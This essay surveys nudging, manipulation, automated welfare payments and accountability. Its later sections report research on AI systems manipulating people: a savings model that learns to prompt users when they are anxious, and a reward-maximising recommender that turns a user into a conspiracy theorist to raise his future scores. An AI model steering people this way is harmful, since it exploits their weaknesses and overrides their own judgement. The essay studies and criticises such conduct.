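# AI systems that steer people's choices and control their money: who can hold them to account

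## What steering, financial control and accountability mean

Governments and companies use software to influence what people do and to decide what money they receive, keep or may spend. A welfare office calculates payments by computer and texts claimants, urging them to apply for work. A bank's fraud software blocks a card. A savings app prompts its user to put money aside on payday, at the time of day when she has agreed to do so before. Some of this software is artificial intelligence (AI), but much of it is not. In either case, someone may want to know who has to explain what the software did and what happens if the explanation is bad.

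Steering means influencing people's choices by designing the messages, defaults, prompts or rewards they encounter. It is adaptive when a system adjusts it for each person using data on how that person responded before. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this hypernudging. Financial control is the power to grant, withhold, freeze or recover a person's money, or to restrict its use.

### Four ways of influencing a choice

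Rational persuasion gives a person facts and reasons and lets them decide. A neighbour who compares two electricity tariffs for someone and recommends the cheaper one is using rational persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add that the persuader is open about their goal and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it.

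A nudge shifts people's behaviour by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or much altering its cost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the word popular in their 2008 book *Nudge*, which says that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. A cafeteria manager who moves the fruit to eye level nudges her customers, but taking cake off the menu would not be a nudge because it removes an option.

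Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason about a choice. For example, a salesman might invent a rival buyer so that the customer panics and signs without reading the contract. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of the rival accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to fit into any definition based on reasoning, since the target usually knows what the other person is doing. Such a definition also risks including graphic warnings about smoking, which work on the emotions but which few people would call manipulative. The definition fits software better than it fits nagging, because the usual worry about software is influence that people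 do not notice or have no chance to weigh.

In *Coercion*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. The standard example is the robber who demands your money or your life.

The boundaries between these four are unclear. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. The facts are the same, but some evidence suggests that more patients agree when they hear the first version. It remains in dispute whether a surgeon who deliberately picks that version is nudging or manipulating, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Someone can manipulate a person into a decision that serves her well, and defenders and critics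 of steering disagree about whether this still wrongs her.

Coercion can be hard to identify because threats and offers are hard to tell apart, a problem that matters a great deal when money is involved. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she agrees, but both definitions need a baseline for comparison. Kiener explains that Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern discussion, distinguished two baselines: what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. Suppose a benefits office will pay the full amount only to people who attend a weekly course. This is a threat if claimants have a right to the full amount, but an offer if the last part of the payment is a bonus the office does not owe them. We therefore have to settle what claimants have a right to before we can tell which it is. Theorists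 also disagree on whether a legitimate threat, such as a police officer's order to drop a gun, counts as coercion. Those who say it does can call a lawful benefit sanction coercive and still think it justified.

Joseph Raz argued that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves her options alone and corrupts the way she chooses among them. This contrast best separates steering from financial control. Steering, honest or not, influences how a person chooses. Financial control affects the options she has, because however clearly she thinks, she has fewer of them when her account is empty.

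### Forms of financial control

In 2019 Philip Alston, then the United Nations' independent expert on extreme poverty, surveyed digital welfare systems around the world. His report covered identity checks, eligibility, the calculation and payment of benefits, fraud detection and risk scoring. Human Rights Watch (2019) summarised the survey and said governments increasingly relied on automated decisions for this work. An automated decision is one that software makes wholly or mainly by itself.

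Eligibility determines whether a person gets money at all. Amnesty International's *Social Protection in the Digital Age* (2024) describes schemes that rank households by factors such as their type of housing, whether they own a radio, a refrigerator or cattle, and how much schooling their members have. Households that qualify on this ranking can receive assistance.

Scoring assigns a number or category to a person or claim. In risk scoring, the number estimates how likely an outcome such as fraud is. A score does not necessarily move money. It may only prompt an investigator to review a file, though this review can delay a payment.

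Freezing stops a person from using money she already has, usually during a check. In debt recovery, an authority claims back what it believes it overpaid, often by deducting it from later payments. Spending limits let a person keep her money but restrict how she can use it. The digital version is purpose-bound money, which she can spend only on specified goods, at specified sellers or after meeting certain conditions.

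The harm from a mistake depends on the form of financial control. A wrong refusal deprives a person of money she should have had. A wrong freeze blocks money she was already counting on for the rent. A false debt can surface years later, after she has thrown away the payslips that would disprove it.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Software can exercise any of these powers by following rules that people wrote or by applying a model that a computer derived from data. A written rule might, for example, reduce a payment by half of any monthly income above a set sum. An official can read that rule in the code, and a lawyer can check it against the statute.

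To build a learned model for fraud detection, by contrast, developers collect past claims and label each as fraudulent or honest. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels reasonably well. The model then scores each new claim, but nobody wrote down why one claim should get 0.8 and another 0.3. If past investigations focused on one district, the training data will contain more detected fraud from that district, whether or not its residents cheat more.

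Many models do not change after training, but others keep adjusting during use to what people do, which is one way to make steering adaptive.

The distinction matters legally in the European Union, whose AI Act applies only to AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only executes rules defined entirely by people. But some expert systems, which apply logical inference to knowledge that specialists have encoded, count as AI even though they learn nothing from data. The guidelines also exclude certain uses of simple statistical methods such as logistic regression, a formula that combines several facts about a case into a probability. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, disputes this in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, arguing that logistic regression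 falls within the Act when an authority uses it to assess who is eligible for public assistance. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Whether a system counts as AI may matter very little to a person whose payment has stopped. Many of the best-documented failures of automated benefit systems involved fixed rules. A system that applies an unlawful rule quickly and identically to everybody can do more damage than any single careless clerk could.

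### What accountability requires

The word has its roots in counting. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to render a count of what they possessed, and his agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), retells this history and observes that the relation has since turned round: citizens now hold the authorities to account. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wanted a definition narrow enough to let an observer check whether accountability exists in a given case. His own checklist has seven entries, which reduce to five parts:

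1. An actor, meaning the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue.
2. A forum, meaning the body to which the actor must answer, such as a court, a parliament, a regulator or an ombudsman.
3. A duty to explain. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, and is not free to stay away.
4. Questioning and judgement. The forum can probe the explanation, and can then approve of the conduct or condemn it.
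5. Possible consequences, from a fine or an overturned decision to a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires that the actor can face consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require possible consequences, because without them the actor is only providing information. He uses the word "consequences" rather than "sanctions" so that his definition includes ombudsmen. In many countries ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they can embarrass an agency or get parliament to put pressure on it, and they often get people redress that way.

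This is stricter than everyday usage. An agency that publishes its source code is transparent, and a forum may find the code useful, but publication alone doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Consulting the public before a launch is participation, which Bovens also separates from accountability because accountability looks back at conduct. Having conscientious officials is not enough either. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality of good officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call officials to account whether they are good or not. The five parts describe the mechanism.

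The actors in this scheme are people and organisations. A program cannot justify itself to a committee or be dismissed, so when software stops a payment, a person or organisation has to answer for it. It can be hard to identify which one, because a ministry may have set the policy, a contractor written the code, another agency supplied the income data and a clerk sent the letter. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Forums often avoid it by holding the whole organisation or its head responsible. Bovens thinks it morally better to judge each individual by their own contribution, but a forum can do that only if it can find out who did what.

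Accountability is democratic when it leads back to the voters. In a parliamentary system, voters delegate power to members of parliament, who delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate much of it to officials. Officials in turn answer to their minister, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters at the next election. Courts, audit offices and ombudsmen are outside this chain. Courts test conduct against the law. Audit offices and ombudsmen mostly cannot enforce their findings, and their influence comes from reporting to parliament or to a minister.

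An institution can be held to account well by courts and watchdogs but poorly by elected bodies. Bovens's example is the European Union's independent agencies, which faced growing scrutiny from the Court of Justice, the European Ombudsman and the anti-fraud office while their link to any elected body remained very indirect. The problem is greater with private companies. A court or regulator can call a payments company to account, but voters cannot dismiss its directors, and parliament can reach it only through legislation or a ministry's contract.

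### A benefits wallet for one million people

To distinguish these ideas, suppose that a national benefits agency gives one million recipients a wallet, made up of an app and a payment card. The wallet calculates each person's monthly benefit by fixed rules and pays it. It also sends recipients personal prompts about saving, looking for work or seeing a doctor. A learned model chooses each prompt based on how the person responded to earlier ones. Part of the money is a food supplement that can be spent only at registered grocers. Another learned model scores claims for risk and flags the highest-scoring ones for an official to check.

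Even small rates affect many people when there are a million recipients. If the model flags 2% of them, 20,000 people come under suspicion, and if half of those have done nothing wrong, 10,000 people are wrongly suspected. If a prompt changes what 1% of recipients do, it affects another 10,000 people, none of whom can be sure that the prompt was the reason.

If the prompts came alone, from a charity with no control over anyone's money, a recipient could delete the app. There would still be concern about whether the prompts help her think or bypass her thinking, and whether she could tell the difference. Accountability would be difficult because she would have little to complain about, having made the choice herself and received no letter refusing her anything.

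Financial control without steering causes a different problem. When the agency stops a payment, the recipient knows at once, and her judgment is unaffected. She needs to find out why, and she needs someone with the authority to correct a mistake to do so before her rent is due. Courts and ombudsmen have long experience with such complaints.

A nudge has to be easy to ignore, but a benefit recipient may well doubt that she can safely ignore an agency that also controls her money. If the agency suggests a budgeting course through the wallet, she may wonder whether refusing will count against her the next time the risk model scores her claim. The software may make no such link, but she cannot see it and cannot risk being wrong, so she takes the course. Kiener reports a similar argument about prisoners, who may feel unable to refuse any request from the people who control their surroundings.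 The comparison is limited, but dependence on a single payer can produce some of the same caution. An agency that sees what people buy can also use that data to choose the next prompt.

Some governments have shown an interest in combining steering with financial control. NYU Law's *Digital Dystopia* quotes Alston as saying that some are increasingly using digital welfare to try to change how people behave, including whether they drink, whom they live with and whether they have children. He saw tougher sanctions accompanying this. The O'Neill Institute's *Privatization of Public Services and the Risks to Human Rights* quotes him as adding that digital welfare often reverses the old idea that a state answers to each person it governs. This is a critic's judgement rather than a measurement. If he is right, accountability is turning back towards what William I had in mind, with people answering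 to the state.

People hold four competing views on systems like the wallet. Defenders of paternalism, which means interfering with or influencing a person's choice for her own good, hold that steering is justified when it helps the people it steers. Some moral philosophers answer that manipulation wrongs people even when they end up better off. Other critics object that such systems escape democratic control, because voters and their representatives can no longer follow or correct what officials and companies do with them. Others reply that law and public bodies can hold the operators to account, provided that courts, regulators and auditors have the powers they need and use them.

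## The case for steering people for their own good

Thaler and Sunstein gave the first of these views its best-known form in 2003, under the name libertarian paternalism. A planner, such as an employer or a ministry, influences people's choices. The approach is libertarian because people keep all their options and can decline what the planner proposes. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that the name is not a contradiction.

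### From predictable errors to helpful defaults

Sunstein and Thaler start from the claim that people often choose badly by their own standards. They count a choice as a mistake if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited powers of thought and no lack of willpower. In a study by Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler, employees saw the likely retirement incomes from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, and two that copied the average and the median choice of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. Similarly, people who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no flood lately. Sunstein and Thaler grant that such findings don't prove that outsiders usually choose better, but their argument requires only that outsiders sometimes could.

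Somebody has to present the choice, and the presentation affects what people choose. When a change in American tax law let employees pay for parking out of untaxed income, the University of Chicago had to decide what would happen to staff who returned no form, and it gave them the tax saving. If it had required a form instead, Sunstein and Thaler suspect that many professors, probably including themselves, would have lost the form and gone on paying more. In New Jersey, the standard car insurance policy was cheap and excluded the full right to sue, and about 20% of drivers paid extra for that right. In Pennsylvania, the standard policy included it, and 75% kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that drivers in the two states want different things.

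Many people would rather not choose for themselves, and Sunstein argues in *Forcing people to choose is paternalistic* that an institution that makes them choose overrides their wishes, as steering does.

The planner will influence people whatever she does, so she has to decide in which direction. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) imagine a cafeteria director who can arrange the food for her customers' good, at random, or to make them as fat as possible. Hardly anyone would defend the last two. She also can't simply give customers what they would have picked anyway if their choices depend on the order of the dishes, so she may as well arrange the food for their good.

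In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure as objectively as possible whether steering left people better off, but their later book *Nudge* uses the standard that people should be better off "as judged by themselves". If a man enjoys smoking and accepts the risk, a planner with an objective measure of health could still call his smoking a mistake. Under the later standard, it is a mistake only if he would rather quit. That standard is easier to defend because the planner helps people reach goals they already have instead of choosing goals for them.

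But the fact that influence is unavoidable does not make paternalism unavoidable. An employer might pick a default because it is the cheapest to administer, without considering what is good for anybody. Sunstein and Thaler define paternalism as an attempt to make people better off, but they show only that planners inevitably affect what people choose. An essay in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes the new paternalists for exploiting framing themselves when they present paternalism as inevitable.

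A more modest conclusion still holds, which is that when someone has to set a default anyway and has good grounds to think one option serves people better, nobody gains if she ignores those grounds. This covers the pension form and the parking form, but not a benefits agency that starts sending personal prompts about saving or seeing a doctor, since the agency could send none. Thaler and Sunstein defend steps of that kind with an argument about self-control instead. Some diners would be glad to find the desserts in another part of the room, because they would eat cake if it were in front of them but can resist it at a distance. That may well be true of some diners, but a planner who relies on it has to know how many.

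### Skinner's stronger claim

Three decades earlier, the psychologist B. F. Skinner had gone much further. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) argued that our culture's survival depends on a technology of behaviour, and that we should not flinch from controlling people. In experiments on animals and humans, he had studied how the consequences of an act make it more or less likely to be repeated. He concluded that the environment controls behaviour, and that the more we learn about its effects, the less remains for an inner self to decide. People who prefer gentle methods, such as advice, believe that they are leaving control with the individual. Skinner called this their fundamental mistake, because they are leaving it with whatever else influences that person, such as advertisers or friends.

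Skinner and the libertarian paternalists agree that leaving people alone is not neutral, but they disagree about the role of a person's own judgement. Thaler and Sunstein rely on her judgement to set the standard of success, and she can refuse the planner's proposal. Skinner sees her refusal as more behaviour with causes in her environment. He called resistance to control "countercontrol", and wrote in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* that it leads at best to "a kind of uneasy equilibrium" and that further progress requires the explicit design of a culture. Libertarian paternalists want to keep one form of countercontrol, the opt-out, permanently.

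In a 1971 essay on B. F. Skinner, available on chomsky.info, the linguist Noam Chomsky asked what objection could remain to "narrow and effective controls" if freedom and dignity are relics of outdated beliefs. A libertarian paternalist can object that the people under such controls would not endorse them and could not escape them, but that objection is hard to derive from Skinner's premises.

### Automatic enrolment in pensions

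The standard evidence for libertarian paternalism comes from the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account into which employers often pay matching contributions. Under most plans in 2003, new employees had to return a form to join. Automatic enrolment signs them up unless they opt out. It is a fixed rule that is the same for every new hire and involves no AI. In a 2001 study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that automatic enrolment raised initial participation from 49% to 86%.

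Most employees also kept the preset contribution of 3% of pay, a rate that fewer than 1% of earlier hires had chosen. The default brought many people into saving, but it probably led some to save at a lower rate than they would have picked, a drawback that Sunstein and Thaler acknowledge.

Automatic enrolment may not leave people with much more money at retirement. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (regular rises in the savings rate unless the employee refuses) or both between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income and escalation by 0.2%. The average gain across all nine firms was 0.6%, whereas the early studies' method would have given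 2.6%. On a salary of $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

Several things reduce the gain. Employees who had to sign up themselves raise their contributions over time and catch up. People change jobs often, and some forfeit the employer's contributions because they leave before they own them. Workers cash out 42% of the money in their accounts when they leave a firm. Many also refuse scheduled increases in their contributions. In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, and 29% accepted the third.

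These estimates come from only nine firms, and Choi and colleagues assume that people who leave a firm join another with the same plan and behave there as they did before. The low acceptance of escalation may also be unusual, since the fund manager Vanguard sees rates of about 60%. But using Vanguard's rates raises the combined effect of enrolment and escalation only from 0.8% to 1.1% of income.

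Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, also studied automatic enrolment, using data from more than 100 American plans and a British panel. He reproduced the large effects at 12 months, but found that by 36 months they had shrunk to a modest average gain in saving, though automatic enrolment still made saving markedly less unequal. Jonathan Reuter, an economist at Boston College, reports in a review that people finance some of the extra saving with debt. Choi still regards the smaller effects as net positives, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*.

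The jump from 49% to 86% is good evidence that a default steers people, but much weaker evidence that it makes them better off. The catching-up suggests that the default matched what many employees would eventually have chosen anyway, which meets the "as judged by themselves" standard, but it also means that these employees gained little more than a head start. More than half of employees opted out of escalation, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped for large savings but reassuring evidence that employees can opt out in practice.

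The figures also don't settle whether anyone should be doing this. Choukhmane finds that automatic enrolment improves welfare if the policymaker is paternalistic or strongly favours redistribution, which gives someone who already rejects paternalism little reason to change her mind.

### Choice engines

Critics of defaults have long complained that one setting cannot fit everybody. A default savings rate of 3% is too low for an employee who could comfortably save 10%, and too high for one with credit card debt who needs all of this month's pay. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, proposes "choice engines" that would use AI to fit advice to the individual. They would help consumers who lack information or who have behavioural biases, such as giving the present too much weight. The aim is to reduce what economists call internalities, the costs that people impose on their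 future selves.

Suppose someone needs a washing machine. One model costs $400 and uses $90 of power and water a year. Another costs $550 and uses $60 a year. Over ten years the second costs $150 less in total, and a buyer who looks only at the price tag will miss this. But if she is moving abroad in two years and will leave the machine behind, the first model saves her $90. A rule that always lists the efficient machine first would steer her to the wrong one. A choice engine that knows her plans could list the better one for her first and still show her both.

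Some utilities send households home energy reports, which are meant to save them money and cut pollution. Some recipients dislike the reports so much that they would pay not to get them. Sunstein (2024) concludes that sending the reports only to people who want them and would benefit could produce significant gains in welfare. The same reasoning applies to the pension default. In 2003, Sunstein and Thaler accepted that the more people's tastes differ, the stronger the case for offering many options. Personal defaults would let a planner keep all the options and vary only which one a person gets if she does nothing.

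In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) suggests that the law might authorise or even require such engines. He adds that they could take harm to other people into account, and might require consumers to do so. Steering people to protect others needs a different justification from steering them for their own good.

Personal fit also requires people to give up some privacy, which the 3% default did not. The payroll office needed to know only that an employee had not returned a form. A choice engine needs information about her debts or her plans to move, and whoever runs it will have that information too.

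*Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) describes an early prototype that encourages people to save energy at home. The design calls for a language model to judge how attentive users are, and how ready to change, from signals such as clicks and hesitation times. The software then picks a type of nudge and writes the message, and a separate module checks every message against ethical and legal rules before the user sees it. The researchers tried the prototype on 15 people, who rated the messages well. The trial shows that such a system can run, but provides very little evidence about whether it makes anybody better off. One of the software architects who reviewed the design worried that an update to the language model could change how it classifies users, and therefore how the whole system behaves.

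### The opt-out and the publicity test

Libertarian paternalists offer two main safeguards. The first is the opt-out, which protects people only if it is easy enough to use. Sunstein and Thaler describe a range, from defaults a person can leave with almost no effort to those where the planner imposes serious burdens on anyone who refuses. In between, a person must follow a procedure before opting out. American workers who waive their right to sue for age discrimination, for example, must have at least 21 days to consider the agreement and seven more to revoke it. Sunstein and Thaler admit that only a thin line separates a libertarian paternalist who makes refusal burdensome from an ordinary paternalist. Even a law requiring motorcycle helmets leaves riders able to go without one and pay the fine.

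The second safeguard is the publicity test, which Thaler and Sunstein adopt in *Nudge* from the philosopher John Rawls. Officials may use only methods that they would be able and willing to defend in public. Automatic enrolment passes easily, since an employer can explain the default to everyone and it will still work. If a benefits agency knew that recipients with nearly empty accounts would agree to almost anything late at night, and timed its prompts for that hour, it would fail the test because no minister would want to defend the timing in public.

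With adaptive steering, though, a model may have set the hour instead of an official, sending more prompts at 11 p.m. because more people agreed to them then. The official can defend the goal he gave the model, but he cannot say whether he would defend its methods until someone has found out what they are. The test also makes him answerable only to himself. In Bovens's terms, it requires accountability as a virtue but provides no mechanism for holding him to account.

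### Mill, missing knowledge and fallible planners

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to compel him, though it may be a reason to argue or plead with him. Libertarian paternalists reply that a default compels nobody. Sunstein and Thaler accept that autonomy matters apart from its results. But they think it would be "fanatical", in matters like savings plans, to let freedom of choice override every other consideration, and they hold that the opt-out respects autonomy well enough. This answers Mill's rule about compulsion, but it leaves open whether an official can wrong someone without compelling her, by making use of her inertia.

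Mill also argued that each person knows her own circumstances and wishes far better than any official does. The economist Friedrich Hayek later made such scattered knowledge central to his case against planning. In an interview on socialscience.international's *Libertarian Paternalism*, the economist Robert Sugden applies the point to libertarian paternalists, who he says have not told us how to find the true preferences towards which they would steer people.

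Thaler and Sunstein suggest three options for a planner who can't measure welfare. She could choose what most people would pick if they had to decide explicitly, make everyone decide, or choose the default from which the fewest people opt out. They acknowledge that what most people would pick may itself depend on the starting point, and that people who are made to decide may decide badly. The third option is also flawed, because if people keep a default to avoid the bother of changing it, a low opt-out rate is little evidence that it suits them. Sunstein and Thaler claim only that a low opt-out rate supports their view without proving it, which seems right.

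AI gives supporters of steering a new reply. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, discusses Mill and Hayek and argues that choice engines can respect freedom of choice while making up for what people don't know. *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute critique of the paper, restates its logic as being that classical liberals trusted people to choose for themselves because people knew best, but AI may now know better, even about what people will want next year.

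This is plausible for facts such as running costs or the small print of an insurance policy, but less so for what a person wants. The engine learns from what people do, and the argument for steering them starts from the premise that what they do is full of mistakes. If a woman spends $200 a month on restaurants and saves nothing, her bank records cannot show whether she lacks willpower or likes eating with her friends. The engine could ask her, and perhaps ask again a year later whether she was glad of its advice. Her answers would be better evidence than her spending, though weaker if a year of steering had changed what she likes. Asking her also makes the engine depend on her own judgement again, which is roughly what Mill recommended.

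Sunstein and Thaler grant that planners have biases and interests too, and say that we should compare fallible choosers with fallible planners case by case. Planners often have to set some default, and the opt-out protects people from bad ones. The essay in Cato Unbound argues that the opt-out may not last. Smoking bans spread from aeroplanes to bars, and automatic enrolment could likewise lead by small steps to compulsory saving. Sunstein and Thaler reply that easy opt-outs reduce this risk, but they also allow that a planner may remove a choice that is demonstrably at odds with the person's welfare. Evidence that people make errors supports setting defaults, but the more of it researchers find, the more easily planners can claim grounds for removing the opt-out as well.

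Using software does not remove the problem of fallible planners. Sunstein concedes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that choice engines may show behavioural biases of their own, and he has warned since 2024 that self-interested companies might use them to exploit consumers. Sellers may also learn to steer the engines. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. Listings written after the release of ChatGPT contained considerably more information that a language model could use to choose products, while human readers found little or no difference. The data cannot show whether sellers did this on purpose. Frey and Ethayarajh also cite experiments suggesting that AI agents are more susceptible than people to the way options are presented.

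A shopper could still ignore the engine's advice. But she would have good reason to only if she noticed that the advice was bad, and she is using the engine because she finds that hard to judge.

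## The case that manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them

Suppose a company's savings app detects that a user agrees to put money aside when she is anxious, so it prompts her on evenings when she keeps checking her balance. After a year she has $1,200 that she would otherwise have spent, and she is pleased. Some moral philosophers think the company has wronged her by getting her to save this way, though defenders of steering would call it a success.

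### What makes an influence manipulative

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by asking themselves what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison. In a robbery, which is a case of coercion, the victim knows why he is handing over his wallet.

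Some of these weaknesses are common to most people, such as the tendency to follow the crowd, while others are personal, such as the hour at which someone gets anxious. Companies can easily find personal weaknesses because phones and websites record so much of what people do. Users also stop noticing an app's design once they're used to it. Susser and colleagues don't regard every nudge as manipulative. A nutrition label, for example, encourages a shopper to slow down and think, but a cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level plausibly does manipulate her customers, because she relies on a bias and they don't notice.

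The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, looks instead at the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. In 1996 he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, a person's attention should go to what matters for her choice, and her emotions should fit the situation. Manipulators try to make people fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the idea.

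In his 2025 version, Noggle holds that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a weak-willed choice. His account therefore covers a teenager who nags her father for a new phone until he gives in against his better judgement. Her case is harder for Susser and colleagues to include because she hides nothing. But it is still disputed whether pressure works through weakness of will.

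The savings app is a harder case for Noggle. If its messages are true and the user doesn't know about the timing, the influence is hidden and exploits a weakness, which is enough to count as manipulation for Susser and colleagues. Noggle would need to find a mistake, but the user's anxiety about money may be entirely justified.

Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, asks what personal data adds to an ordinary nudge. She compares a speed hump with the directions on Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. The directions adapt to each driver, and if the driver ignores a turn, the software works out a new route from the car's current position. The operator of an adaptive system can also draw on trends among other users, and can keep the data and use it for other purposes. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, whereas Facebook can change what millions of people see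 at once.

People don't object when a navigation app changes the route to a destination the driver chose, so adaptation can't be wrong in itself. Yeung objects to companies that use such adaptation for their own ends, exploit people's lapses in reasoning and keep the method secret. She calls this steering "extremely powerful", but she infers its power from how the systems work and did not measure it.

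Learned models are also a problem for definitions of manipulation that require intention. Perhaps nobody at the savings company decided to exploit anxiety, and a model tried different hours and kept those that produced deposits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses, including dropping the intention requirement or calling the result merely "manipulation-like". The philosopher Michael Klenk suggests that people manipulate when they don't care whether their method shows the other person any reasons. His proposal fits this case well, because the company chose to reward the model for deposits and never checked how it obtained them. It also identifies an organisation that can be asked to explain itself.

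### Process and outcome

Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm, because it works against a person's ability to deliberate. It causes outcome harm only if it also changes what she believes or does, and the change is bad for her. The woman with the extra $1,200 has suffered no outcome harm. Her complaint is about the process, and the extra money doesn't change how she was treated. If a neighbour opens her post, finds an overdue bill and pays it, she is better off too, but she can still object to his reading her letters.

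Susser and colleagues likewise say that manipulation harms "the process of decision-making, not its outcome", even when it leads people towards goals they chose themselves. They say it harms people by reducing their autonomy, the ability to decide for reasons that one recognises and endorses. A man whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him. Susser and colleagues would also condemn a psychiatrist who advertised to people he suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they felt worst, even though some of them might well benefit from seeing him.

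A person who doesn't know why she acts can also make bad plans. If the saver believes she has become disciplined, she may take on a mortgage she can afford only with the app's help, and then delete the app.

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong in every case. A common view is that it is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against an act but other reasons can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. He may be right to do so, but if an honest method would work, he should use that.

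Thaler and Sunstein's argument that planners can't avoid influencing people does not remove the objection. In the encyclopedia's example, a passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival out of the door so that the rival misses a job interview. The comparison is a little unfair to the cafeteria manager, who has to put something at eye level and means her customers no harm. It applies better to the savings company, which did not have to track anyone's anxiety.

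Other philosophers doubt that a loss of autonomy explains why manipulation is wrong. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who thinks online manipulation reduces autonomy has to test this empirically. Sarah Buss makes the related point that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make their own choices.

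But the complaint can rest on Massimo Renzo's argument that a manipulator uses another person's reasoning as a tool for his own ends. Renzo thinks this is true even if the manipulator's end is her happiness, because he doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is a separate kind of wrong. She thinks wrongful manipulators always violate some other right, so the saver would have to say which right the company violated, perhaps one concerning the use of her data. The objection would then cover fewer cases, but it would still hold even if she benefited.

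### When steering changes what people want

Thaler and Sunstein's standard, that people should be better off "as judged by themselves", is harder to apply when steering changes what people value. Suppose a person values option A at 60 and option B at 40. After months of steering, she values A at 50 and B at 70, and she switches to B, which is the worse option by her old values and the better one by her new values.

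| Values used | Option A | Option B | Effect of moving from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60 | 40 | Loses 20 |
| After steering | 50 | 70 | Gains 20 |

She is the judge in both rows, so the standard no longer settles whether the steering helped her. Nor does averaging the results, which gives zero. A company that cares only about her satisfaction at the time would claim a gain of 10, because she now gets 70 from B and would have got 60 from A without steering. That comparison assumes that a point means the same before and after the steering. Even if it does, somebody still has to decide which of her values count.

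In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in AI systems that influence the preferences they are meant to serve. Developers usually model a person's preferences as a single fixed reward function, a formula that scores each of the system's actions. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the formula changes with the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can affect.

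In one example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. After three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system built to maximise the sum of Bob's reactions will convert him, even though he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems do something close to this when they learn by trial and error to maximise clicks over time.

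Using only a person's original preferences would protect Bob, but it can hold other people to preferences that harm them. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count, and each either risks letting the system influence people in ways they don't want or is so cautious that the system often can't do anything.

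*Constructive Alignment* (2026) summarises a cautious rule that allows conduct only if it is at least as good as inaction under each of the person's possible reward functions. The rule forbids the move from A to B because she loses 20 by her old values. It would also stop a piano teacher from teaching a reluctant pupil to like Bach.

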